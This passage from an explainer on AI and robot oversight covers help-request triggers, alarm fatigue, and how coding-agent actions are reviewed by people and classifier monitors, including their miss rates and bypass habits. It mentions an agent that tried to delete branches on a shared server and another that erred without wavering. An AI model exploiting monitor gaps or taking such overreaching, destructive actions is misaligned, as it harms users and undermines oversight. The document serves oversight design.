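In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67% of them. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their total probability reached a target, completed 75% but asked in 81%. Without help, the robot completed 51%. In a second test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps. KnowNo raised its success rate from 38% to 74% but asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. That may be too often for an overseer with fifty robots, even if it suits a person with one.

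Some of these questions may be about harmless ties. Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch a soda when there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table and either is acceptable. They extend their guarantee to such cases by requiring only that at least one acceptable option survives. But the robot asks whenever more than one option survives, so if the model gives each drink a probability of 45%, the robot may well ask a question whose answer doesn't matter. An overseer could avoid this by comparing the values of the surviving options and letting the robot pick one if they are about equal.

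### Setting a budget for interruptions

KnowNo fixes the failure rate and lets the number of questions vary. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does the reverse. The supervisor chooses the share of time steps at which a robot may ask for help, and the method calculates the thresholds from that budget.

In one method, a robot asks for help when a state is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much an ensemble of policies disagrees about the action, and risk by its estimated chance of failure. With a request budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that only 1% of past states exceeded it. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to place a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each rate is close to the budget, but they total nearly 2%, so an overseer with a strict cap should divide that cap among the triggers.

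Both triggers were useful. After training with this method, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 49 when the researchers removed either trigger, and in 57 when a person watched continuously during training and decided when to step in.

The method also applies a stricter test for giving control back to the robot than for taking it away. The robot resumes only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median. If the two tests were the same, a robot near the threshold might hand control back and forth every few seconds. Each handover, however brief, makes the person stop what they are doing and work out what is going on.

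Hoque and colleagues measured this cost with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. The table compares their method with two others that also let the robots ask for help:

| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

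The people who answered the fewest requests did best at both jobs. When the same people gave up the game and watched all three robots continuously, the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. Ten people is a small sample, but constant watching doesn't seem to be a good substitute for well-chosen requests.

### Learning to defer

With a fixed trigger, the agent hands over whenever its uncertainty is high, whether or not the expert would do better. In learning to defer, designers train the handover rule on both the agent's and the expert's mistakes. If the agent would be wrong in 30% of cases of a certain kind and the expert in 40%, the rule should leave those cases with the agent, however uncertain it is. If the agent would be wrong in 10% and the expert in 2%, the rule should hand over if the 8-point drop in the error rate justifies the expert's time.

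Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks with many steps by training controllers on the results of each alternative. The approach needs examples of how the expert performs, and the rule becomes outdated if the expert gets tired or a different person takes over.

### Waiting for the signal to persist

A single uncertain step is often noise. An overseer can reduce false alarms by smoothing the signal over time, as Wong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *WISER-RL*, do for a robot that learns from one demonstration. The robot's policy draws eight candidate sequences of movements, and the method scores how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1. It then updates a running average:

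new average = 0.75 × old average + 0.25 × latest score

When the average crosses a threshold, a larger GPT model takes over for the rest of the attempt. Suppose the average is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6. One step with the maximum score of 1 raises the average to only 0.55, which doesn't trigger the switch. A second raises it to 0.66, and the larger model takes over. With a threshold of 0.8, the switch would take four such steps in a row.

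In four sets of simulated tasks, the peak of this average distinguished failed attempts from successful ones with scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. Failed attempts probably also last longer, which gives them more chances to reach a high peak. The trigger flagged some successful attempts too. By design, the score rises when a policy has several distinct ways of doing the same thing, so a harmless tie can cause a false alarm.

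The other common approach is to wait for several flags in a row. If false alarms occurred independently at 5% of steps, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 sets of three steps. Neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real reduction is much smaller.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) used this approach in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a video-streaming system that chooses the picture quality of each segment. The system switched from a learned policy to a simple, well-tested rule after repeated signs of uncertainty. They compared three signals: unfamiliar network conditions, disagreement among five value functions, and disagreement among five separately trained agents. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three performed equally well on familiar networks.

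They then tested 30 combinations in which the network differed from the one used in training. All three signals improved on the learned policy's typical and worst results. But disagreement among agents was clearly the least reliable, and its average result was worse than choosing the picture quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar networks, and the threshold had to be set so high that the detector missed real trouble. If this is right, harmless ties make the detector less sensitive to danger, in addition to wasting a reviewer's time.

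Waiting for more flags is a bad idea when one step can do permanent damage. A rule that needs three flags in a row can't stop an agent from deleting a database in a single command. The overseer should use smoothed triggers for problems that build up gradually and check each irreversible action individually.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with too many alarms for decades. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days and counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but audible alarms still averaged 187 per bed per day.

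Specialist nurses examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. An overseer should therefore track both the share of flags that are correct and the share that lead to a useful action.

Drew and colleagues also describe a 2010 death that drew public attention to the problem. A patient's monitor repeatedly sounded alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

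*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) studied 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. They responded more slowly at busy times, mostly to the less severe alarms. At the rates in the study, an extra 100 alarms per hour would add about 21 seconds to the response to a less severe alarm and less than one second to the response to a severe one.

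This suggests ranking helps. The monitors used different sounds to indicate severity, and staff prioritized the most urgent alarms. The study was observational, so other features of busy periods may explain some of the delay. Its data also couldn't show which alarms were false. Most alarms came from technical faults such as loose sensors, which better maintenance could reduce without changing the medical thresholds.

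*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of fatigue. People may have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Fewer flags would reduce overload, while grouping repeated flags from the same agent into one would help with repetition.

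### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers face a similar problem with coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a particular action but rejected 39% of its plans.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

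The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a practice environment instead of on their own projects, but the result is still worrying. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of the dangerous steps they see, they will catch about 4 of the 28 that reach them after filtering, which cancels the benefit of the filter. In the example with a loss of 1,000 minutes, setting r to 0.136 raises the threshold for a worthwhile review from 0.6% to 3.6%. Reviewers who know that one flag in seven is real may pay closer attention than these testers did, but the overseer should measure this by occasionally planting a known dangerous case.

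Tired reviewers also catch little of what a classifier misses. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

People often turn off frequent permission requests, much as hospital staff silence alarms. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command that began with the word "python", which lets the agent do almost anything.

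Experienced users still supervise their agents, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

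The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of those stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague request. Some of those choices may have been harmless ties and others real conflicts between priorities, but the data don't separate them. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

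### Letting another model review first

Both companies now use a second model to review most of the actions that would have required a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions that the first stage has flagged:

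| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 steps were dangerous, about 1% of flags would be real with the first stage alone and about 17% with both stages. This is a real example of the trade-off in the value-gap filter, though the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions and could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

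When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The system asks a person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Waiting for repeated flags is safe here because the classifier has already stopped each action.

OpenAI's system works similarly. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox that limits what the agent can affect. The second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

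These figures show how much time the systems save, but they are weaker evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt people even less. In a separate test with artificial examples, OpenAI's reviewer rejected about 90% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer, and that it is never shown what an agent does inside the sandbox.

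### A triage procedure

The procedure proposed below combines methods from this and earlier sections. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately but not the whole procedure, so an overseer should first run it alongside existing reviews and compare the results.

1. **Check the stakes and whether the agent could undo each action.** The overseer should judge both by their own values, because a tie in the agent's reward can hide serious harm. If the worst outcome is minor and easy to reverse, let the agent run. Otherwise, hold the action if waiting is safe.
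2. **Estimate the value gap.** If one action is clearly better in the overseer's values, direct the agent to take it. If the estimate has a wide error bar, treat the question as open. If the average gap is close to zero, continue to the next two checks.
3. **Compare the action values across an ensemble or a list of hypotheses.** If different hypotheses favour different actions, calculate the value of information and look for the missing fact.
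4. **Split the value gap by objective.** If large gaps cancel out, the agent has conflicting objectives. If neither this check nor the previous one finds a large difference, treat the state as a harmless tie.
5. **Choose the cheapest response that would help.** The overseer should step in only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the interruption.

| What the checks find | Cheapest useful response |
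|---|---|
| Low stakes or a harmless tie | Let the agent run |
| A missing fact would settle the choice | Have the agent gather information |
| The choice depends on priorities that nobody has specified | Ask the user or designer about priorities |
| Serious harm is possible, and no answer will arrive in time | Stop the agent |

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The first, a list of irreversible commands, can settle many cases in a fraction of a second. For most of the rest, the overseer would have to rely on learned values and save rollouts for the few flags with the highest stakes.

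An incident at Anthropic shows how the steps might work. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Suppose that another agent, given the same request, wavers between the two, and that both meanings are equally likely. The values, in minutes of work, might be:

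| Action | User meant local copies | User meant the shared server | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local copies | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete from the server | −100 | 10 | −45 |

At the first step, the overseer holds the action because deleting from the server could destroy other people's work. The value gap is 50 in favour of deleting only the local copies, so the agent should do that if nobody is available to answer. If the user is available, knowing which meaning the user intended would raise the expected value from 5 to 10, so the agent should ask if the question takes less than five minutes of the user's time.

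### Auditing steps that raised no flag

The procedure starts with a flag, so it can't catch an agent that does the wrong thing without wavering, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's replay. The overseer therefore needs to set aside some reviews for unflagged steps.

Purely random audits are a slow way to find rare mistakes. In the opening example, the detector leaves 94,915 steps unflagged each day, and 10 of those are dangerous. An overseer who audited 20 of them a day would find a dangerous one about every 16 months. Finding nothing wouldn't be very reassuring either. If 600 audits over 30 days turned up no dangerous step, the overseer could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous steps among unflagged ones was below about 0.5%, but that could still mean almost 500 a day.

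Concentrating the audits on irreversible actions helps a lot. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them. At that rate, there would be about 800 irreversible steps a day here, and about 760 of them might raise no flag. If 600 audits within that unflagged group found no dangerous steps, the overseer could put the group's upper limit at about four dangerous steps a day.

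The overseer should still audit some of the flags that the filter dropped. It should also audit some of all the other steps, in case the list of irreversible actions is incomplete. To estimate the overall rate of missed danger, the overseer has to weight each audited step by the inverse of its chance of being selected. For example, if the overseer audits one step in 1,000 from a group, each dangerous step it finds there represents about 1,000 dangerous steps.
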